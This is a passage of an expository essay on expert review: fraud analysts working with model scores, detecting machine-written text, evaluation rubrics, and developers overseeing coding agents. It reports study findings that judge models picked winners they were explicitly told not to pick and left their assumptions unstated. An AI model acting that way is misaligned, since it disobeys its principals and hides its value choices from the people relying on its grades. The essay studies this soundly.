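Early customers reported large improvements. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reports that, after installing Falcon, Colonial National Bank cut its losses by as much as 50% on counterfeit cards and cards that never reached their owners. At Mellon Bank, which used a rival neural network from Nestor, investigators began to identify four frauds a day, 28 times as many as before, and blocked accounts waited two days for an investigator instead of 11. Neither bank had a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, according to American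 Banker's *Card Briefs*.

American Express also moved towards learned models. In an interview cited by Harvard's *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*, Ash Gupta, who managed the company's credit risk, gave two reasons. The models were far more accurate than the handwritten rules of the 1980s and 1990s, and the company could retrain them faster than it could revise the rules.

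Learned models are harder to question, however, because a neural network cannot list the rules it applied as a rule-based program can. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes how HNC, the company that made Falcon, added a "Reason Reporter" that gave analysts reasons to go with each score. FICO, a credit-scoring company that later bought HNC, presents this as a way to help analysts act on the riskiest payments.

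### What the labels miss

A model can learn only from payments whose outcome is known. If the system approves a fraudulent payment, the card's owner will probably dispute it, and the shop will have to return the money. This reversal, known as a chargeback, labels the payment as fraud. A declined payment can't lead to a chargeback, so nobody learns whether the buyer was honest unless the buyer complains or someone investigates.

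Suppose a model declines every order sent to a warehouse because thieves used it last year. The thieves have since moved on, and honest customers now use it. The model will keep declining their orders, and its training data will never contain evidence that this is a mistake. Analysts, like other reviewers, rarely find out which payments they were wrong to decline.

The company could approve a random sample of the payments it would normally decline. If it approved 20 out of 1,000 and eight proved fraudulent, its best estimate of the fraud rate among all 1,000 would be 40%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate but let more fraud through.

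Chargebacks also arrive late, because cardholders may not notice a fraud for weeks. If 1,000 frauds got through in November and cardholders had reported 600 by the end of the month, a model retrained on 1 December would treat the other 400 as honest payments. Waiting until March would correct most of these labels, but by then the thieves might be using other methods.

Thieves also respond to the system. They can try several purchases, see which succeed and change whatever seems to cause a refusal. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that lax checks attract more fraud once criminals discover them.

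A good analyst who sees four oddly similar orders in one morning may suspect a new fraud method and ask for a temporary rule that day, long before there are enough chargebacks to retrain a model. But this works only if the filter sends those orders to the analyst. If they get low fraud scores, the system will approve them automatically, and the analyst won't know about them until customers complain.

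### What scores and explanations did for analysts

Two experiments tested whether a model's score, or an explanation of it, improves an analyst's decisions. In the first (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*), three professional analysts reviewed real payments from the range of scores that people normally review. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The researchers tried three common methods for producing these lists: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

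Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and methods, but with payments that each analyst had not seen before.

| What analysts saw | 2021 accuracy | 2021 average time | 2022 accuracy | 2022 average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 s | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 s |

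In the first experiment, the analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy fell to barely above 50%, the rate expected from guessing because half the payments were fraudulent. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, although the improvement over the score alone could have been due to chance. With only the payment data, the analysts agreed moderately well with each other (kappa = 0.41). With the score, their agreement fell to about the level expected by chance (kappa near zero), but this comparison used only about two dozen payments.

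Half the payments in the study were fraudulent, an artificially high share compared with about 15% of the payments these analysts normally review. The analysts seem to have kept expecting fraud at about the usual rate. Their recall and false-alarm rates imply that, without the score, they declined only about a quarter of the payments.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used the real fraud rate and let analysts escalate difficult payments, as they do at work. This time the score improved accuracy. The analysts caught about 49% of the frauds with or without the score, but the share of honest payments they wrongly declined fell from 19% to 12% with it.

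Accuracy is a misleading measure at this fraud rate, because someone who approved everything would be right 85% of the time. That is better than the analysts did in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues preferred a measure of money:

share of revenue lost = cost of wrong decisions ÷ possible revenue from honest payments.

They assumed that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the payment's value. They also assumed that an honest payment could bring in four times its value, once from the sale and three times from later purchases. Wrongly declining an honest payment has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, so it costs 0.8 times the payment's value on average (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).

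By this measure, the analysts lost 9.5% of possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If all payments had the same value, approving them all would have lost about 13% (0.15 × 3 ÷ (0.85 × 4)). The analysts were therefore useful even though their accuracy was below 85%.

The score saved 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in escalations, from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, because the researchers added ten minutes for each escalation. The score seems mainly to have made analysts more willing to decide alone. Practice may also have helped, because the analysts always worked without the score before working with it.

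Analysts were slower with the explanations than with the score alone, and their decisions were no better. Lists of randomly chosen features, or of irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address, produced similar results. Yet genuine explanations made the analysts more confident. They felt sure of 12% of their decisions with only the data, 24% with the score and between 27% and 36% with the different kinds of explanation.

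In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for something closer to precedents. They wanted to know whether a reason matched their team's usual practice and how accurate similar explanations had been for earlier payments. A language model could write them a fuller summary with this information. But the analysts had felt more confident with explanations that didn't help, so if they liked the summary, that would be poor evidence that it improved their decisions.

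The results also show the danger of using analysts' verdicts as labels. Only 31% of the payments they declined were fraudulent when they worked without the score, and 42% when they had it. A company that recorded every declined payment as fraud would train its next model on fraud labels that were mostly wrong. The experiments may have a milder form of this problem, because payments that the retailer had originally declined could not have led to chargebacks.

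If analysts performed as well on the 10,790 alerts in the earlier example as they did with the score in the experiment, they would stop about 390 of the 1,000 frauds and turn away about 1,200 honest customers. At the retailer's assumed costs, and with payments of equal value, their mistakes would cost the equivalent of 2,180 average payments. Approving every alert would cost 2,400, and declining every alert almost 8,000. Human review saves little in this example because so few of the alerts are fraud. The analysts made a bigger difference in the experiment, where the proportion was about twice as high.

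### Choosing which cases to leave to people

The retailer sends people the payments its model is least sure about, an approach known as rejection learning. This approach takes no account of whether people judge those payments better than the model does. A more ambitious approach, learning to defer, trains a system to predict which decision-maker, the model or a particular person, is most likely to judge each case correctly. One analyst might be good with gift orders and another with travel bookings. The system needs only their past decisions and the outcomes, so it could make use of skills that neither analyst can explain.

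It needs many decisions from each person. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, found only two suitable public datasets of real decisions by several reviewers. One had 4,374 X-ray images, and the other had 1,471 tweets, with an average of 87 judgements from each worker. They therefore created a larger dataset with a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and 50 simulated fraud analysts.

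For each application, a simulated analyst starts with the right answer and changes it to the wrong one with a probability that depends on the application's details and the fraud model's score. Some analysts follow the score closely, some use only a few details, and some wrongly reject older applicants more often. Each can handle a limited number of cases.

Alves and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work. The system always declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to the analysts until they had no time left, and approved the rest. The researchers combined the errors into a single loss figure, in which one missed fraud counted as much as about 19 wrongful rejections.

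| Who decided | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 |
| Model, with analysts chosen at random | 746–768 |
| Model, with analysts chosen by their predicted errors | 765–790 |

The simulated analysts improved on the model, but trying to match cases to their strengths gave worse results than assigning cases at random. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict each analyst's errors well. The data also had only one analyst's verdict for each case, as a real company's records usually would.

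Matching worked better when all the analysts were simpler. For example, with a team of analysts biased against older applicants, the better of the two matching methods had a loss of 682 to 714, compared with 712 to 736 for random assignment. A real analyst who relies on remembered cases may be harder to predict than these analysts.

Giving analysts more cases hardly helped either. With random assignment, the loss was 752 to 768 when they could take up to a fifth of applications and 746 to 759 when they could take up to half. Most of the benefit evidently came from the riskiest applications below the automatic cut-off.

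These figures can't show how much real analysts would contribute, because the researchers chose how often the simulated ones made mistakes. Simulated analysts also never notice a new trick or remember an order from last week. Alves and colleagues say that anyone who wants to use such a system would have to collect decisions from real experts.

Measuring an analyst's recall for each fraud method would take time. An analyst who sees five frauds a day, spread evenly over 20 methods, would see 55 of each kind in a working year of 220 days. This is enough to estimate their recall for each method to within about 13 percentage points, but by then the thieves may have abandoned some of those methods.

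## Reviewing the output of language models

A poor answer from a language model may look good enough that nobody complains, whereas a fraudulent card payment usually leads to a complaint. Many requests, such as drafting a letter or planning a week's meals, also have no single right answer. Reviewers therefore depend heavily on judgement. Organisations try to write that judgement down in a rubric, a list of grading criteria, and often have a second language model apply it.

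The question of whether a person or a machine wrote a text has a definite answer, so researchers can use it to test whether people develop a reviewing skill just by reading a lot of machine output.

### Recognising machine writing

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine freelancers to judge short nonfiction articles. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines. A language model wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles, so the topic gave readers no clue to whether a person or a model had written an article.

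Four of the freelancers didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. In a first batch of 60 articles, they caught 57% of the machine-written ones but also flagged 52% of the human ones, so they were more or less guessing. The other five often used language models for editing, copywriting or creative writing. They caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Both groups felt confident, rating their confidence at 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 on average.

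These five experts then judged four harder batches, for a total of 300 articles. In one batch, a model had paraphrased the articles, and in another, OpenAI's o1-Pro was told to disguise its style. The table shows the percentage of the 30 machine-written articles in each batch that each judge caught.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
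| Majority of the five experts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Expert 3 alone | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| Pangram (commercial detector) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| GPTZero (commercial detector) | 100 | 97 | 100 | 77 | 47 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 100 | 93 | 100 | 57 | 7 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the experts' guidebook | 100 | 97 | 100 | 80 | 3 |

The experts' majority vote missed one machine-written article and flagged no human-written ones. Pangram, in its mode designed for disguised text, also missed one machine-written article and wrongly flagged four of the 150 human-written ones.

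Nobody trained the experts or told them which of their verdicts were wrong. They probably got feedback from their own work, because someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that a chatbot wrote it. In a few months, they would read thousands of paragraphs whose source they knew, which is close to the practice that Kahneman and Klein recommend.

Expert 3's scores show how suddenly such a skill can fail. o1-Pro's articles often contained contractions and slang, which this expert took as signs of a human author. Expert 3 hadn't mentioned formality in the previous two batches, but cited it in two-thirds of explanations for the o1-Pro batch. A publisher who had hired Expert 3 after the first three batches would have had no reason to expect this failure. The group's majority verdict stayed correct because the other experts relied on different signs: one focused on vocabulary, another on whether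 quotations sounded natural, and another on how the article flowed. Because Expert 3 voted "human" every time, at least three of the other four had to be right about each disguised article, and they always were.

Panels of experts are expensive, though. The freelancers earned $2 per article, so five opinions on one article cost $10, and checking a million articles would cost $10 million. Russell and colleagues accept that human review can't cover high-volume work such as forum moderation.

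### What the experts could write down

Unlike the chick sexers, these experts could explain their judgments. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, especially lists of exactly three things and the pattern "not only … but also". They mentioned grammar in 25%, because machine text had too few mistakes, and originality in 24%. The nonexperts had looked for some of the same things but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine and believed that people make fewer grammatical errors than models do.

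Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of clues and combined the lists into a guidebook. When they gave the guidebook to GPT-4o, the model's overall recall rose from 71% to 76%, while its false alarms rose from 7% to 9%. Recall reached 78% when they also asked the model to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1 did worse with the guidebook than without it. For example, its recall on articles written by Claude fell from 67% to 30%.

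This apparent failure to codify the skill is hard to interpret because the test was unfair in two opposite ways. The guidebook had an advantage on the first four batches because the experts' clues came partly from them, much as Biederman and Shiffrar's rule had an advantage on the pictures they had used to find it. The last batch was new, but o1-Pro had been given the same guidebook and told to avoid everything in it. The experts still caught all 30 of those articles by majority vote. They noticed, for instance, that the disguised articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." more often than human writers do.

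The experts may therefore have known more than they had written down, or GPT-4o may have been bad at applying what they wrote. Giving the guidebook to the four people who had been guessing would be a closer parallel to the chick-sexing experiment.

Written clues also go out of date. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only one expert noticed. By the time anyone could have circulated this clue, o1-Pro was using the names of real people instead. All these models date from 2024, and an expert who learned from them may have to learn again for the models of late 2026. Regular users would get that practice by using the new models, but somebody would have to rewrite a guidebook.

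### Criteria that change during grading

Most reviewers have to decide whether an output is good, which is harder to define than who wrote it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who built products with language models try to write down what they wanted from the outputs. Participants checked a model that picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, turned them into automatic checks and kept the checks that best matched the participant's grades.

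The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Participants sometimes added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and sometimes reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

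Other criteria were ambiguous. All the participants wanted output without hashtags. One took this to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only one of them. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Suppose a housing association uses a language model to draft replies to tenants who report repairs. A manager writes three criteria, then grades ten drafts.

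| Before grading | What the manager saw | After ten drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Names the fault the tenant reported | Nothing unexpected | Unchanged |
| Gives a date for the visit | Drafts 5 and 7 asked when the tenant would be at home | Gives a date, or asks for what is needed to set one |
| At most 80 words | Draft 8 had 95 words because it explained how to turn off the water | At most 80 words, not counting safety instructions |
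| No criterion | Draft 3 offered a visit on Thursday for a smell of gas | In an emergency, first tells the tenant how to stay safe |

The original rubric fails drafts 5, 7 and 8, while the revised one fails only draft 3, the most dangerous. The manager has therefore changed four of the ten verdicts. If the manager had given the original rubric to a colleague or a judge model without grading any drafts first, people might not have noticed the problem until a tenant smelled gas.

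Some of what looks like tacit knowledge is therefore knowledge that people can easily state once a case reminds them of it. The neonatal nurses in the first section also did better when interviewers took them through particular incidents.

### Improvement or overfitting

The changes may also make a rubric worse. A rubric overfits if it suits the outputs its author saw but works badly on others. The gas criterion would be right whichever model wrote the drafts, but the new criterion about dates is more doubtful. It may be a sensible correction, or the manager may have got used to a model's noncommittal drafts. The participants who moved from "all" to "most" proper nouns may likewise have lowered their standard to what the model could do.

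*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people of the kind they serve. Each participant read a request, wrote criteria for a good answer, then read answers from three models and revised the criteria. Five language models did the same task.

Some of the changes were clear improvements. One dietitian saw an answer that recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, and added a criterion against both. But seeing the answers also drew attention to their presentation. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw the answers, but afterwards they added or revised an average of 4.2 such criteria each. The criteria from the dietitians, their clients and the language models also became more alike, because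 all of them began to include features of the answers they had just been shown, such as bulleted lists.

The language models' criteria were the most closely tied to the answers. They mostly described what the answers contained and did not add criteria for what was missing. After reading the answers, one model produced a criterion that required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar. A dietitian who had read the same answers wanted to leave the term out. A rubric that a model derives from flawed answers could endorse their flaws.

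Szymanski and colleagues therefore advise experts to write their criteria before they see any output, and to return later to look for errors and omissions. That seems sensible, but they did not test whether criteria from either stage lead to more reliable grades. The manager could test the two rubrics by collecting new drafts from a different model and asking a colleague who had seen neither rubric which drafts were fit to send. If grades from the revised rubric matched the colleague's judgments more often than grades from the original did, the changes were probably improvements.

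Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs, and the outputs change whenever someone edits the prompt or replaces the model. They compare the process to a court refining its tests as new cases arrive. But a court also publishes its reasons. If the manager similarly records which draft prompted each change, a successor can at least see that the date criterion came from two drafts by one model, and reconsider it.

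### When the criteria conflict

Even a finished rubric can fail to determine which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares the two, while Answer B briefly recommends one of them. Each answer passes (1) or fails (0) each of the rubric's four criteria, but the rubric doesn't specify the criteria's weights.

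| Criterion | A | B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

A wins by 0.40 with the first set of weights and loses by 0.40 with the second. Both sets are compatible with the rubric, so it supports neither answer. In general, for any set of weights,

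A's lead = sum over criteria of weight × (A's score − B's score).

The rubric supports answer A over answer B only if A has the higher weighted score under every set of weights the rubric allows, and it supports B only if A always has the lower score. If the rubric allows all positive weights, the winning answer must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. A judge who picks a winner in any other case has added a view about what matters most. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't state that view.

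They tested six downloadable language models on 4,200 pairs of answers. To rule out misreading, they told the models which answer was better on each of five criteria, or that the two were equal. They instructed the models to declare the result undetermined if the criteria conflicted, and explicitly prohibited counting which answer won more criteria. Every model was right about all 2,855 pairs where the rule gave a winner or a tie. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, the models still picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

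The researchers then swapped the order of the answers. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, it chose the one that won more criteria, following the majority rule that its instructions prohibited.

These were fairly small models working without step-by-step reasoning. When Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning switched on, the models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements, but the researchers had again told them which answer was better on each criterion. Models that had to read and judge the answers themselves did worse. Even with an explicit rule, the much stronger GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 trials on conflicts that four human raters had agreed about, and downloadable reasoning models did so in as many as 25 of 29. The models may have scored the answers differently from the raters. When GPT-6.1-sol had no instructions about trade-offs,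 it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 other conflicts.

A manager who prefers the shorter of two letters has weighed brevity against detail too, and may not be able to say how much each counts. Past decisions can help show this. If the manager once chose A over B in the campus example, then naming two options and mentioning the cost must together outweigh choosing one option and keeping it short. That precedent settles every later case with the same pattern and rules out the second set of weights. With enough precedents, someone could estimate the weights, much as Goldberg did for the clinicians who judged personality tests.

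Even if people agreed on how to weight the criteria, they could still disagree about the scores. Pan and colleagues used data in which people had scored pairs of answers on several criteria and also chosen the better answer overall. They looked at pairs in which one answer scored higher on some criteria and lower on none. Raters' overall choices contradicted their own scores in only 0.6% of such pairs, but contradicted the average of other raters' scores for the same answers in 28.8%.

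Two people can share a criterion such as "helpful" and still disagree about how helpful the same text is. The 0.6% figure may look better than it should, because raters may have decided which answer they liked and then filled in scores to match. Either way, a judge model that applies the rubric perfectly to somebody else's scores could still often disagree with the person it is supposed to represent.

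### What rubrics do well

Rubrics have advantages over an expert's unexplained verdict. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a good rubric as one whose criteria are explicit, organised, independent of one another, and open to checks that another person could repeat. For example, if a reviewer says that a letter omits the date of the visit, anyone who disagrees can look for the date.

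A rubric can also catch what people overlook. Several participants in the EvalGen study didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which a few lines of code can check perfectly. Some rubrics also grade the intermediate steps, which Chen and colleagues point out can expose faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

A reason that people can check may still be wrong. Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on 100 product descriptions, 49 of which they considered bad. Checks based on four criteria the researchers had chosen caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also rejected 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical conversations, the checks rejected 10% of the good summaries but caught a third of the bad ones. A newer model would probably write better checks, but it couldn't check for something that nobody had put into a criterion.

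Reviewers can combine rubrics with judgement by using each where it is reliable. A judge model could decide when one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on some, and a person could decide when the criteria conflict, if the model reliably recognised those cases. In Pan and colleagues' test set, people would have had to review about a third of the pairs, although the share in real work could be quite different. Some participants in Szymanski and colleagues' study deliberately left criteria vague to show where reviewers would need to talk. Rewriting every criterion as a yes-or-no question would have hidden where those discussions were needed.

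### How developers check coding agents

Many software developers now review the work of coding agents, which are programs that use language models to plan changes to software, edit files and run commands with little supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversaw such agents in the summer of 2025.

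Developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything, and hardly any of them watched it work. They listed files it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided the work into pieces small enough to check. One said it helped to have a sense of what the agent usually gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. Developers used this tacit knowledge of the agent's past failures to decide how closely to instruct it.

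Afterwards they reviewed the code, which they found harder to understand than code they had written themselves. After each correction they had to read it all again, in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work. Others relied on shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They ran tests and took a pass as proof that the code was correct.
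- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

Skimming can work well for someone who has seen many failures, as a radiologist's first impression can. But it depends on experience, and the last shortcut applies when a developer has none. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The freelancers who couldn't recognise machine writing were also confident in their judgement.

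Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, as the experts on machine writing did. Two agents trained on much the same code may well share some errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because no one can read everything an agent produces. The study didn't measure how many errors each shortcut missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. Agents in late 2026 often complete work that would take a person a day or more, so reading every line has become harder.

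### Why graders regraded everything

Teachers who oversee an AI grader would save time if they checked only the doubtful grades. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology to find the errors in an AI's grades for 82 test answers. Participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

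Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon realised they couldn't finish, and many found the work frustrating. One said they had slipped back into old habits because the page looked like an exam. Participants were also unsure what they were responsible for and knew little about where the AI was likely to make mistakes. Some felt they owed the students an assessment by a person.

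Graders also have a good reason to regrade, since someone whose standards are partly tacit may have no way to check a mark except to form their own. The French railway planners in the section on chick sexing similarly found it easier to make a plan than to check one. Forming an opinion first, as Pesapane recommends for radiologists, may also protect graders from being swayed by the AI. Faas and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so participants may have caught more errors by regrading than by a quicker method. But regrading everything takes longer than grading without the AI.

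Participants then designed their own screens. They wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence and to look first at unusual answers, zero or full marks, and students who had narrowly failed. Two groups left out the button for approving individual answers because it would have tempted them to check every answer.

The choice of what to check also determines which mistakes a reviewer can find. One participant checked only answers with full marks, which was efficient but meant that every correction took points away from a student. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and found the work more satisfying. Sorting by the AI's confidence has a similar weakness, because reviewers can miss mistakes in high-confidence answers. They could also check a small random sample of the remaining answers to estimate how common those mistakes are.

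One group invented a "Board of Shame", where graders could share strange or funny answers. They wanted it mainly for entertainment, but it would also give every grader unusual cases to remember, like the album of rare chicks that Biederman and Shiffrar suggested.

### Where the next reviewers will come from

Experienced developers learned to recognise bad code by writing it and having to fix it. If agents do the writing, newcomers may not acquire this skill, and experienced people may lose it. There is the same worry in medicine, although the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed.

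Anthropic, the maker of Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Respondents preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could quickly "sniff-check".

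That check takes experience. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior engineer, and only somebody with experience would have seen the danger. Another engineer knew a lot about how their team's code worked that Claude did not. They could have explained it, but it was quicker to do the job themselves. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge. It stayed unwritten because recording it took longer than it saved on any one task.

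Some staff worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to criticise code as well as write it. One said junior colleagues asked them fewer questions because people now asked Claude first. The juniors may get faster answers, but they have less contact with people who have the tacit knowledge. These are employees' own accounts at a company that sells the product, and they describe the models of August 2025.

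Usage data also suggest that people who work with coding agents get less practice in deciding how to do a task than in deciding what to do, though a reviewer has to judge both. Anthropic found that in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

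The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, according to Anthropic, and that is the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

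What people did with the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How they used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as they went along | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
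| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last row had the highest score even though they let the AI write their code, so delegating the writing doesn't have to prevent learning. But only 26 people had AI, about four per row on average, and they chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more curious. A trial that assigned people to these approaches would show whether the approach itself affects the score.

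More than half the participants had at least seven years of programming experience, so the results are more about learning a new tool than learning to program. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of working with Trio. It also couldn't show how well either group would have recognised subtle failures, which probably takes far more than two tasks to learn.

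Some teams are trying to restore the contact between colleagues that agents have reduced. Fortune (2026) reports that people on Anthropic's Claude Code team began to feel lonely at work because they spent so much time with their agents. The team started lunches where engineers program in pairs and show each other how they use the tool. Fung, who described the lunches to the magazine, said she learned something every time she watched somebody work. A colleague watching an experienced engineer can see which lines the engineer stops to reread, including ones the engineer wouldn't think to mention.

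## Training a monitor on judgements nobody can explain

An expert who can't explain a judgement can still supply thousands of examples of it for software to learn from. Distillation here means training an automated monitor to reproduce reviewers' verdicts, so that it can check far more items than they could. The formulas Goldberg fitted to clinicians' verdicts, discussed in the first section, are an early example.

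Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated how psychotic each patient was from 11 personality-test scores alone. Goldberg fitted the formulas to their ratings without using the patients' diagnoses. The table shows how well the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

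| Psychologist | Own ratings | Formula fitted to those ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The gains were small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the person they copied. Formulas fitted to half the patients also did better in 86% of the comparisons on the other half, and formulas fitted to only 86 patients did better in 72% of the comparisons on new patients. An organisation could therefore copy this kind of judgement from a few days of an expert's work.

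However, a formula fitted to a poor judge was still poor. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling a typical psychologist, as it did with radiologists' first impressions, but it requires every psychologist to rate every patient.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined the results of many such comparisons and also found that the formulas generally beat the judges. The formulas' advantage was larger when the right answer was an objective fact than when it was a test score or somebody's opinion.

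### Why a copy can beat the original

A formula gains accuracy by removing the psychologist's inconsistency, such as rating the same profile differently on Friday than on Monday. But it also discards anything the psychologist knew that a weighted sum can't express. The lens model, a standard tool in research on judgement, separates the two effects:

judge's accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

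All the terms are correlations. "Cues" are the facts that the judge sees, such as the 11 scores.

- **Re** is how closely the best possible weighted sum of the cues follows the truth.
- **Rs** is how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judge's ratings.
- **G** is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is high if the judge tends to be right when departing from the formula.

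The formula fitted to the judge follows itself perfectly, so its Rs is 1. The second half of the equation disappears, leaving

formula's accuracy = G·Re.

Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.8. The formula's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The first term of the judge's accuracy is 0.54 × 0.8 = 0.43, and the second term is C × 0.8 × 0.6. If C is 0.1, the judge's accuracy is 0.48, which is lower than the formula's. If C is 0.5, the judge's accuracy is 0.67, which is much higher than the formula's. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.23.

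C therefore represents valid knowledge that the formula misses, and distilling the judge into the formula would lose that knowledge. For the typical psychologist in Goldberg's data, C was only 0.08, and it would have had to be about 0.13 for the psychologist to match the formula. At one of the seven hospitals and clinics the patients came from, C was 0.19. There the typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.20 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.13 for the formula.

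The low average is striking because Meehl had chosen a task that simple formulas were supposed to do badly on, since psychologists believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any one score. An expert's belief that a judgement is too subtle for a formula is therefore weak evidence that it is. Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned a rule about size, shape and colour, designed so that it could not be expressed as a weighted sum. After long practice, one participant's judgements had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers. A weighted sum fitted to those judgements reached 0.89.

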